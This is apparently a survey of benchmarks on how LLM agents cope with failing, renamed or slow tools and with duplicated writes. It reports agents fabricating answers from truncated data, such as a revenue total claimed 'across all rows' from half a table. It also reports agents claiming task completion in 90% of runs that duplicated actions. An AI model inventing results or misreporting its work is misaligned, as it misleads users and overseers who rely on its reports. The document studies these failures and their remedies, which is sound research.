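The evidence that windows increase failures is stronger for some models than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed four of 20 episodes with windows and none of 20 without. If windows had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. But across all three models, 17 of 60 episodes failed with windows and none of 60 without, which is hard to attribute to chance. Toh and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so more than one model may have failed on the same few difficult episodes.

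Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, completed no episodes in the scrambled baseline but at least one in the condition that added random timeouts. The timeouts are unlikely to have helped it, so the result shows how much a single episode can matter.

### Retries after a timeout

Toh and colleagues measured how often an agent repeated a call immediately after it timed out, and how often it repeated the call at any later point. They also divided failed episodes into those in which the agent used up its budget and those it ended early. The table gives these figures for seven models. The retry rates come from the condition with timeouts alone, and the other two columns are averages over all the scrambled conditions.

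| Model | Retried immediately | Retried at some point | Failures with budget exhausted | Failures by early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 79% | 98% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13% | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17% | 43% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 21% | 0% | 100% |

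Toh and colleagues interpret a high retry rate as a sign that the model has understood a timeout as noise, but the retry rate is a poor measure of this. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated only 19% of its timed-out calls and still completed most episodes, while GPT-5.4 repeated 59% and often gave up. Toh and colleagues may still be right that smaller models such as GPT-OSS 20B take the timeout as evidence that they have misunderstood the tool, and drop a correct guess.

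Exploratory calls may be part of the explanation. An episode with timeouts took Gemini 3.5 Flash about 94 actions, although the episode's five tasks require only 25. If an agent repeated a timed-out call only when a task needed it, it would retry about a quarter of its timeouts, which isn't far from 19%. It could ignore the rest because it can often solve a task without knowing what the other tools do. A better measure would count retries only for calls whose results the agent needed.

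A low retry rate also can't explain why the weakest models failed, because GPT-OSS 20B completed no episodes even in the scrambled baseline, where nothing timed out.

With all three stressors, a timeout looks more ambiguous because the agent might suspect that the tool has been renamed. Toh and colleagues report that most models retry less in that condition, but the share of timeouts eventually retried fell for only eight of the 15 models. It fell from 59% to 44% for GPT-5.4 and rose for the three strongest models, including from 79% to 89% for Sonnet 5. Confusion between timeouts and renaming therefore doesn't explain Sonnet 5's collapse.

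### Early exits and exhausted budgets

Agents failed most often by giving up early, which accounted for more than 80% of failed episodes for ten of the 15 models. This is always a mistake in ScrambleToolBench, because every task has a solution and unused actions have no value. But a deployed agent's actions cost money and may have side effects, so giving up early could sometimes be useful.

An agent that quits an episode early also fails the remaining tasks, so failures cluster within episodes. With all three stressors, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 2.35 tasks out of five, or 47%. If it had solved each task independently at that rate, it would have completed about 2% of episodes. It completed 20%, so its failures were concentrated in the other episodes, many of which stopped early.

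Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never gave up. In all seven episodes that Gemini 3.5 Flash failed with windows, it used up its budget of 100 actions, so it might have succeeded with 150. Toh and colleagues did not test other budgets, but they acknowledge that agents with a large enough budget could recover from renaming by trying every name.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in another benchmark, *ToolBottleneckBench*, that 91.5% of the failed runs they could grade exactly had hit a limit in the software around the model. Only 5.5% of failures were wrong conclusions.

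They then made the maximum length of a single response sixteen times higher. Under the original limit, showing the agent 128 tools instead of 8 lowered success by 43.7 points in the six setups whose responses were cut off most often. Under the higher limit, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. This limit was on text, so the figures don't carry over to ScrambleToolBench's limit on the number of actions. But they do show that an engineer should vary a limit before blaming failures at that limit on the model's reasoning.

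### Open and expired windows

In one clear example from the logs, Gemini 3.5 Flash adjusted its behavior to a window. When it opened the window, it noted the ten-action limit and wrote that it "must avoid all diagnostic or exploratory calls". It planned to decode the data, check the network address and submit the answer, and did so in three actions. Avoiding exploration at that point makes sense, because the agent could have explored more freely before the trigger command.

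Gemini 3.1 Pro also responded well when a window expired. After receiving an invalid-state error, it inferred that the reset had erased its intermediate values and wrote "I must backtrack to step 1". It then ran the trigger command again to open a new window and repeated the sequence. Toh and colleagues report that weaker models missed the reset and tried to use values that were no longer valid.

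These are selected examples. Toh and colleagues do not report how many windows expired, how many agents noticed, or how many finished the sequence at the second attempt, so there is no recovery rate for expired windows. The examples show that these models can backtrack correctly under a limit, but an engineer would need to know how reliably they do it. Other experiments measure recovery from lost progress more directly.

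Because a window lasts ten actions and the budget is 100, an agent can usually open several windows in one task. The seven window episodes that Gemini 3.5 Flash failed all exhausted the budget, so they probably involved repeated expiries or a long search rather than a single mistake. The published figures don't show which.

### Persistent memory

Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a written memory made up of two tables. One lists what each tool seems to do, with a level of confidence, and the other lists the steps that solved earlier tasks. The surrounding software adds both to the model's input before every action, and the model can revise them whenever it acts. The tables remain after resets and when the model moves to a new task.

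On average, memory raised completion by 14 percentage points with renaming, 13 with windows and 9 with all three stressors. With windows, memory raised Qwen 3.6 27B's completion from 15% to 35%. A written recipe should help with windows because the agent can repeat the sequence after a reset without working it out again.

In the combined condition, the best-known improvement was Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 20% to 50%, or from four episodes to ten. If memory made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 9-point average improvement amounts to about seven extra episodes across the four models, nearly all of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the evidence that memory helps with combined stress comes mainly from that model.

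Memory also had drawbacks. After a renaming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with memory (2.8 times per task) than without it (2.4). Toh and colleagues suggest that the table can preserve a wrong entry if the model doesn't correct it. They also say memory makes retrying more stable under combined stress, but the data are mixed. With memory, the share of timed-out calls that agents eventually repeated rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.5, and fell for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B.

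### Reasoning effort

Users can set how much some models reason before acting. Toh and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5, in the scrambled baseline and with renaming.

| Model and setting | Scrambled baseline | With renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 55% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 85% | 60% |
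| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 100% | 100% |

The reasoning setting also affected whether Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up. At low effort, it ended the episode early in all 27 of its failures. Sonnet 5 instead exhausted a budget in all 11 of its failures. An engineer who lowers the reasoning setting to save money may therefore get an agent that gives up, even if the same model persists at a higher setting.

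Lower effort did not save many tokens either. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number per solved task at every effort setting. With renaming, Sonnet 5 used about 13,300 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,700 at medium and 11,700 at high. These figures include the tokens used in failed episodes.

At higher effort, Sonnet 5 made fewer calls to names it had already tried and had fewer failed searches. These measurements don't support the claim in the paper's summary that more reasoning only amplifies an expensive brute-force search. However, more reasoning did not lead either model to a particular shortcut.

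The shortcut, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing, works because each renaming moves seven names around a circle. Suppose the agent calls the old name of its file reader and gets the ping tool instead. It then tries the ping tool's old name. If it keeps doing this, it finds the file reader after at most six extra calls. This would add an average of 4.25 actions to a task.

At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 5.6 times that many extra actions and Sonnet 5 spent 7.5 times as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a random choice, and Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%. These results are weak evidence about reliability, because the agents had no reason to expect names to move in a circle and real software updates seldom move them that way. By the end of the first task, the two models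 had successfully called only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools, so their records of the old names also had gaps.

Toh and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort in their tests with timeouts or windows. More reasoning might help an agent finish within a window, since reasoning uses no actions.

### Results on newer models

No one appears to have published ScrambleToolBench results for models newer than those in the original paper. Two later benchmarks partly overlap with ScrambleToolBench, and one of them uses tools with ordinary names.

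In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) ran agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The agents had to read files, create a specified issue and write a report, while Gupta injected visible errors such as rate limits and temporary server failures. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case where recovery was possible. This agrees with the finding that random failures reduce strong models' performance only slightly. However, the tasks were simple because the instructions supplied the text of the issue and the report, and the surrounding software also retried some calls automatically.

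Bursts of errors caused more trouble in an earlier experiment by Gupta, which compared runs where GPT-6.1 Sol received recovery advice with matching runs where it received a neutral reminder. In 17 pairs, the model failed with the advice and succeeded with the reminder, and all 17 involved repeated server errors. ScrambleToolBench's timeouts are an easier test because, at a 15% failure rate, three independent timeouts in a row occur only about 0.3% of the time.

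The closest evidence on how newer models handle unannounced changes comes from *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The agent must choose the best of four actions in simulated cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. It can run trials to work out the hidden rule that determines the best action, but the rule changes partway through without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62, the two highest scores among eight models.

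Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's score. Giving the agents more evidence about the rule, so that they depended less on their own trials, raised the average by 9.4 points. As in ScrambleToolBench, having to learn how an unfamiliar environment works hindered the agents at least as much as the change itself. But this benchmark changes decision rules, not tool names, and has no random timeouts or execution windows. The newest models have not been tested with failing tools and a ten-action window.

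## Experiments that make tools fail

ScrambleToolBench injects only brief, explicit timeouts, but four other experiments use longer-lasting or less obvious failures. ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) makes a chosen tool fail either explicitly or silently, and either for one call or permanently. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) lets every tool fail at random and compares prompts. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disables the first suitable function that the agent tries and checks whether the agent finds another way to do the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford) runs agents in RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and counts how often they invent an answer.

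| | ToolMaze | ResiliBench | Hell or High Water | RetryRealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 | 5,040 | 830 | 30 |
| Tools | 270, simulated | 30, simulated | 4,450 database functions | 8, mostly real |
| Models | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| What fails | A preset tool | Any call, about 20% of the time | The first suitable function tried | The first call to a preset target |
| Limit per run | 25 steps | 10 turns | A budget of turns | 20 steps |

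### Random failures and prepared plans

In ResiliBench, a tool call has a base success rate of 0.8. A failed call returns one of five errors, such as a timeout or a rejected input. The baseline prompt contains only essential task information, and the chain-of-thought prompt also tells the model to reason step by step. Another prompt adds a workflow, which is an ordered plan of tool calls.

Ao and colleagues derive these workflows from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices with partly random results. Each state describes the situation, here which tools have run, whether they worked and how far the task has progressed. Each action is a tool call, which leads to a new state with a probability that depends on how often the tool fails. A policy *π* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy maximizes the expected total reward:

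$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. At first the reward favours finding and using the tools that the task needs, and later it favours calling them efficiently and in the right order. *ResiliBench* uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network, by trial and error, to find an approximately optimal policy. The trained policy then produces a sequence of calls, which is used as the plan in the prompt.

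Averaged over the seven models, agents fully succeeded on 62.1% of tasks with these workflows, 51.4% with the baseline prompt and 50.8% with the chain-of-thought prompt. The workflows helped every model, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Chain-of-thought instructions helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt four.

The gain from workflows probably has little to do with handling failures. Ao and colleagues count a full success only if all the tools ran correctly and in the proper order, and the workflow gives the agent that order. They also tested workflows with deliberate mistakes, such as missing steps or wrong parameters. Success with these averaged 54.3%, still above the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 20.0%, but the other six models averaged about 60%, up from 51% without a workflow, which was most of the gain they got from the optimal workflow.

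Random failures alone don't easily explain the 51% baseline either. If each turn allows one call and calls fail independently 20% of the time, an agent that retries after each failure will get at least five successful calls within ten turns 99% of the time, and at least eight 68% of the time. Unless most tasks need nine or more calls, many of the task failures must come from the agents' own mistakes.

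A control condition with working tools would settle this. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) includes one, comparing random rejection of 0%, 10% and 30% of calls. Even the 10% rate noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty.

### Finding another route

Hell or High Water tests permanent failures, and Wang and colleagues designed it so that the agent always has another way to complete the task. They started from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and kept the questions whose query contains a smaller query. One is about the salaries of everyone who reports to a manager with a given first name. The agent can answer it with a single function that takes the manager's name, or it can use one function to find the manager's staff number and another to list the people who report to the manager with that number.

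The functions have names such as "function_987", so the agent has to search for them by description and read their documentation. When it first calls a function that belongs to a correct solution, that function stops working for the rest of the task. The agent receives an error message that the function is unavailable, with a suggestion to try a different one.

The table gives each model's accuracy, and the ratio between the two conditions.

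| Model | No failures | First function disabled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 0.55 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current agents. The causes of failure are more informative. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12% to 26%, the function appeared but the agent did not use it.

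Wang and colleagues also ran a version without search, with all the available functions listed in the prompt. When only the three relevant functions were listed, disabling one hardly affected Qwen 2.5. When 81 were listed, its accuracy after a failure fell below 40%. The agents were mostly willing to switch tools but could not find a replacement, so a backup tool is of limited use to an agent that has to find it among thousands.

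ToolMaze gives similar results with newer models. In some of its tasks, a single tool can replace the one that fails. When that failure was explicit and permanent, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 74% to 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 81% to 55%. In other tasks, the agent has to replace one chain of several tools with another. On those tasks, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 74% to 38%, and Sonnet's fell from 79% to 23%.

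Wang and colleagues found no such penalty for backup routes with several calls. One possible reason for the difference is that a ToolMaze agent may have to backtrack when a tool fails partway through a chain.

They also gave agents only irrelevant functions, to test whether the agents would recognize that a task was impossible. Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying.

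### Explicit and silent failures

ToolMaze has 100 tasks for each of four structures: a single chain of tools, a chain with a replaceable tool, a chain with a replaceable sequence, and a longer task that combines several such choices. The shortest route takes about 5 steps in the simplest tasks and 11 on average in the longest. Zhu and colleagues ran every task once without failures and once with each of the four failure types, which gave 2,000 cases for each combination of model and prompt.

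The instructions for generating silent failures require errors that common sense or basic logic can detect without outside information, such as a negative price, a count of ten next to an empty list, or a confirmed booking without a booking number.

The table shows the success rates of two models with a standard prompt and with one that warns of failures. The last column shows the recovery rate with the warning, averaged over all nine models.

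| Failure | Sonnet 4.6, standard | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | Average recovery rate, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – | – |
| Explicit, transient | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% | 81% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Silent, transient | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% | 18% |

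Silent failures were much harder to handle than explicit ones. Under the standard prompt, the six open-weight models completed only 2% to 12% of tasks with a silent failure. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent failures than for explicit ones.

Transient silent failures show most clearly why silent failures are hard. Only the first call returns corrupted data, so the agent can recover by repeating the call. Agents recover from explicit transient failures about 81% of the time, so most of the shortfall on silent ones must come from not noticing the bad data or not acting on it.

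### A prompt that warns of failures

The agent receives a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that different combinations of tools may work. The warning includes instructions to check whether each result is coherent and usable, and to stop and report the failed step if no available approach can complete it.

The warning helped Sonnet 4.6 most on explicit transient failures, raising its success rate from 49% to 76%, almost its rate without failures. The model could evidently retry, but often did not without the warning. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate with such failures rose only from 68% to 71%.

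Part of the improvement comes from telling agents what the benchmark accepts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and never mentions stopping, so an agent that kept trying may have been following its instructions. But when a permanent failure blocks the only route, Zhu and colleagues score a clear report of the failure as the correct outcome. On tasks with one route and an explicit permanent failure, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 9% to 60%.

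This objection doesn't apply to transient silent failures, where repeating the call is correct under both prompts. Gemini's rise from 7% to 43% there is better evidence that the warning makes a model check its data.

Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with failures, so they did not measure whether it makes agents perform worse when tools work. A warned agent might reject good data or repeat calls unnecessarily. Most calls in a deployed system succeed, so an engineer would need to measure these false alarms before adding such a warning.

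### Fault tolerance and model size

For the six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the success rate without tool failures and to the recovery rate, each against the logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in the success rate but only 4.88 in the recovery rate, so by this measure fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly.

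Six models from several developers are too few to support such a precise ratio, and the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in their training. The two Qwen 3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, offer a closer comparison. Under the standard prompt, their success rates when no tools failed were 41.5% and 42.0%, and their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. An elevenfold increase in size barely changed either measure, so the fitted trend depends largely on differences between model families.

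Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Larger models were generally more accurate, but disabling a function lowered accuracy at every size. Both experiments suggest that using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem of tool failures, although neither separates the effect of size from that of training.

### Invented answers after partial data

Tasks in RetryRealistic, such as adding up revenue from a database, require a minimum of two to seven tool calls. The nine fault types include timeouts, locked databases, refused permissions and truncated results. Each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a transient fault, while persistent faults never clear. Every task has another route to the answer.

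Kaynar and colleagues ran each of four models 525 times with faults. They had a language model compare each final answer with the known correct one and sort it as correct, invented (a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure. Workarounds counted as correct, and answers that stated no result counted as honest failures.

| Model | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
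| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Haiku recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek but invented answers more than three times as often, so recovery and invented answers need to be measured separately. The smallest model's low success rate may have little to do with faults, but Kaynar and colleagues report no success rates for the 90 runs they made with each model without faults.

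The type of fault strongly affected how agents failed:

| Fault | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows in a table. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. When a tool refuses permission, the agent gets no partial data that it could turn into a plausible answer, and the error message is hard to mistake for data.

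The 38% figure probably understates the problem. Of the 324 runs assigned a truncated result, only 223 received truncated data. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call or the result could not be truncated. If every invented answer came from the 223 affected runs, the rate among them would be 56%.

Among runs with persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once invented answers 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those that repeated it three or more times. This does not show that retrying prevents invention, because truncated results look like successes and so fall into the low-retry group. When the fault was truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on them.

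A controlled comparison supports this explanation. The researchers kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same, and changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented answers in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after a refusal.

In the same comparison, honest failure was about equally common after partial data (23%) and after a refusal (24%), which weakens the claim that refusals lead to honest failure. Correct answers were more common after a refusal (60%) than after partial data (42%), which suggests that a clear refusal prompted agents to look for the data elsewhere. The 78% rate of honest failure after a denied permission therefore reflects how hard that fault was to get around. When the researchers allowed agents to change the file's permissions, DeepSeek's success on that fault rose from 10% to 82%.

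Some of these "invented" answers were calculated from incomplete data. An agent that adds up half a table makes a different mistake from one that invents a booking code, although both mislead the user. The first agent might have noticed the missing rows by counting them another way, but the tool's output contained no error message.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents had the evidence to notice a fault before they relied on the faulty result. The researchers injected faults into 1,191 runs on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. An agent can discover this by looking up the reservation, but may do so only after telling the customer that the change went through.

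Agents relied on the false information in 44 runs where contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, the agent acted before checking, rather than ignoring evidence it had. Requiring a check after each change could address that mistake, but an agent that overlooks evidence it already has needs a different remedy.

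### Reasoning, honesty instructions and a checking agent

When Kaynar and colleagues repeated the runs without step-by-step reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but the share of invented answers rose from 17% to 26%. Reasoning also made little difference to success in ResiliBench, but that benchmark does not separate invented answers from honest failures, so it could not show whether reasoning reduced invented answers.

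Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up values reduced fabrication from 17% to 14%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction helped most after explicit refusals. It did not help after truncated results, where the rate was 38% without it and 40% with it, because agents that don't notice missing data have no reason to report it.

The researchers then added a checking agent called the Monitor. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any used by the agents it supervises. After an error appears, the Monitor reviews each step and can tell the agent to stop repeating a hopeless call or to return to the original question. It can do this up to five times per run.

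Before the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks the values in it. It recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows, and looks for the stated values in the tools' output. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate the answer. A language model then judges only whether the answer addresses the question. If the Monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily make the run fail.

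This design replaced an earlier version that asked a language model whether the answer was invented. That version rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong, so its rejections were little better than chance.

With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 46% to 56% and invented answers fell from 17% to 11%. The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Some of that gain may come from the advice of a much stronger model rather than from the checking itself. Haiku's rate of invented answers fell by 7 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers fell by 6. Supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps.

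The Monitor helped least with truncated data, where the rate of invention fell only from 38% to 32%. It starts reviewing steps only after an error, and truncated results don't look like errors, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final check also passes a total calculated correctly from incomplete rows. A checker would need information that the tool did not return, such as the expected number of rows, to catch this mistake.

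### Fixed faults and random faults

ToolMaze, Hell or High Water and RetryRealistic tie each failure to a particular tool or step. Every model that reaches that point encounters the same failure, so researchers can compare recovery rates directly. But most runs contain only one fault, whereas a real outage can disable several tools at once or return after it seems to have cleared.

When tools fail at random, as in ResiliBench, an agent can meet several failures in one run. But an agent that makes more calls also meets more failures, and it is hard to tell whether a run succeeded through luck or skill.

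*Bench2Robust* (2026) combines the two approaches. About 40% of calls fail at random or return corrupted data, and in some scenarios some routes are also blocked for the whole run. The benchmark allows at most two random failures in a row on the same tool, so a third consecutive error means the route is blocked. This is a much clearer signal than a real tool provides.

### What counts as recovery

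The experiments reward different behaviour. Hell or High Water accepts a correct answer reached by any route, while ResiliBench also requires the proper sequence of tools. An agent that stops after every permanent failure would do well on ToolMaze's single-route tasks but badly on Hell or High Water.

Strict scoring can also make procedural mistakes look like failures to recover. Of the 1,879 runs that Gupta could score fully in AgentFaultBench's main comparison, 318 failed even though they left the files and issues in the correct state. All 318 lacked a valid final message, and nearly all had also skipped required reading.

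ToolMaze's combined score has a different problem. It includes a recovery cost, which for a successful run is

$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,c^*)},$$

where *c* is the number of tool calls the agent made after the failure and *c*\* is the smallest number possible. An unsuccessful run that met the failure costs 1. But a run that never reached the failure costs 0, so an agent can improve its score by failing early. Under the standard prompt, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 has a better combined score than Sonnet 4.6, although it completed 22% of all runs and Sonnet completed 33%. Without the cost term, Sonnet would rank higher.

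Like Rabanser and colleagues, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats fault tolerance as separate from consistency, and it also measures robustness to reworded instructions.

### Differences between models and between fault types

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in whether an agent invents an answer, and the model explains 3.8%. These figures support their conclusion, but the two factors together leave about 90% of the variance unexplained. The task and chance must account for much of the rest.

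Their conclusion does not apply to whether the agent succeeds. The rate of correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68% across models and from 7% to 60% across fault types. Excluding denied permissions, the range across fault types narrows to 33–60%, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the type of fault.

In ToolMaze, success rates varied more by failure type than by model. Under the standard prompt, the nine models' average success rates across the four failure types ranged from 17% to 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate alone ranged from 7% to 60%, depending on the failure type.

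These comparisons depend on which models and faults the researchers chose. RetryRealistic includes a small Llama model alongside much stronger ones, which widens the range of results, and ToolMaze includes silent failures that almost no model handles. An agent's overall recovery rate on a benchmark can be misleading if the mix of tool failures in deployment is different.

### The missing element of time

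All four experiments stop a run after a fixed number of steps or turns, but none compares different limits, so the results cannot show whether agents change their choices when few actions remain.

Timeouts in these experiments are mainly error messages. ToolMaze's simulated tools can return "Gateway Timeout" without delay, and ResiliBench also treats a timeout as one of its five errors. Iannillo and colleagues instead inject timing failures at the interface between the agent and its tools.

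Waiting before a retry also has no benefit in these tests. A transient failure in ToolMaze affects only the first call, and in RetryRealistic each retry has the same 50% chance of success whether the agent waits or not.

The measures also do not include time. ToolMaze's recovery cost counts extra tool calls, so a call that takes a minute adds as much as one that takes a tenth of a second. An agent could recover with the fewest possible calls and still finish after a flight hold had expired.

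## Experiments on undoing and repeating half-finished work

Retrying is safe when the failed action changed nothing. Backtracking is harder because some of the earlier work is still valid. Suppose the booking agent has held a seat, paid for a hotel and emailed the traveller, and the airline then changes the flight. The agent has to notice the change, which may appear only in a record it has no reason to read again. Then it has to work out which steps are still valid. It needs a new seat, but the hotel booking is fine unless the new flight lands a day later. It can cancel the hold on the old seat but can't unsend the email, and it must not pay for the hotel twice when it repeats the steps.

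Checking that a record exists is not enough to detect half-finished work. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an invoice record that lacks some required fields. The paper's software checks every expected value before it allows a retry, and it allows only one retry per operation. The check can return "unknown", because a recent change may not be visible yet.

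### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

Suppose the agent pays for the flight and the call times out. The request may never have arrived, the charge may have gone through, or the server may still be processing the payment, so retrying without checking may charge the traveller twice.

Repeating a payment request can charge the customer twice, but an idempotency key makes it safe to repeat. The key is a unique label that the agent creates for the intended payment and sends with the request. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without charging again. This works only if the agent sends the key with the first attempt and reuses it on every retry.

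The table shows how many times the traveller pays under each response to the timeout.

| What happened to the payment | Give up | Retry at once | Check, then retry if no charge appears | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the server | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Went through, but the reply was lost | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Still in progress, and completes later | 1 | 2 | 2 if the check comes too early | 1 |

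### Duplicated writes

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents make this mistake. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services that include billing, email and software deployment. A hidden ledger records every change that takes effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Li tested nine models with several kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 25,930 runs. Agents in the basic setup could make up to 40 tool calls, and a simulated clock ran during each task, but there was no deadline.

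The six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Change went through, reply lost | 0.5% |
| Change went through, server reported an error | 8% |
| Request still in progress at the timeout, completed 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% |

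These models almost always checked before retrying, which prevents duplicates when only the reply is missing. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing and the agent sent it again. In one run, Opus 5.5 posted an announcement, received a timeout, looked for the post, didn't find it and posted again. The original then appeared too. GPT-6 Astra did best on this fault, duplicating the action in 25% of runs. In one run it asked a human operator instead of guessing.

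Being able to look up past changes can even lead agents to duplicate more of them. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the affected writes when a service offered a lookup, compared with 13% when it didn't and they usually asked the operator instead. That advantage depends on an unusually good operator, who always knows the truth and answers within 15 simulated minutes.

Blind retries by the surrounding software were much worse. When a call times out, many software libraries silently repeat it before the model sees any error, so an engineer who connects a careful model to such a library loses the benefit of that care. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every change happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

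Keys reduced duplicates more than any other remedy. When every service accepted them, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried in-progress requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or created a new key for the retry.

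Small changes in wording can affect whether an agent reuses its key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna a second key alongside the valid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the second key was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family reused the valid key every time.

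Users would seldom learn of a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li's low figure for lost replies also depends partly on the instructions, which ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models, mostly because of the weaker ones. Agents may check far less often in other settings. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent received an ambiguous reply in 310 runs. It looked up the state first in 63 and retried first in 12. In the other 235 it did neither, although the change had not gone through in 116 of those.

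Agents can also make the opposite error of leaving the work undone, which a count of duplicates misses. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) found that when the first write had never happened, agents recovered validly in only 39 of 576 runs. With clearer instructions about what counted as an effect and how to recover, they did so in all 576. The models were evidently able to recover, so the first result reflects the instructions more than the models' ability.

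### Competence and recovery in UndoBench

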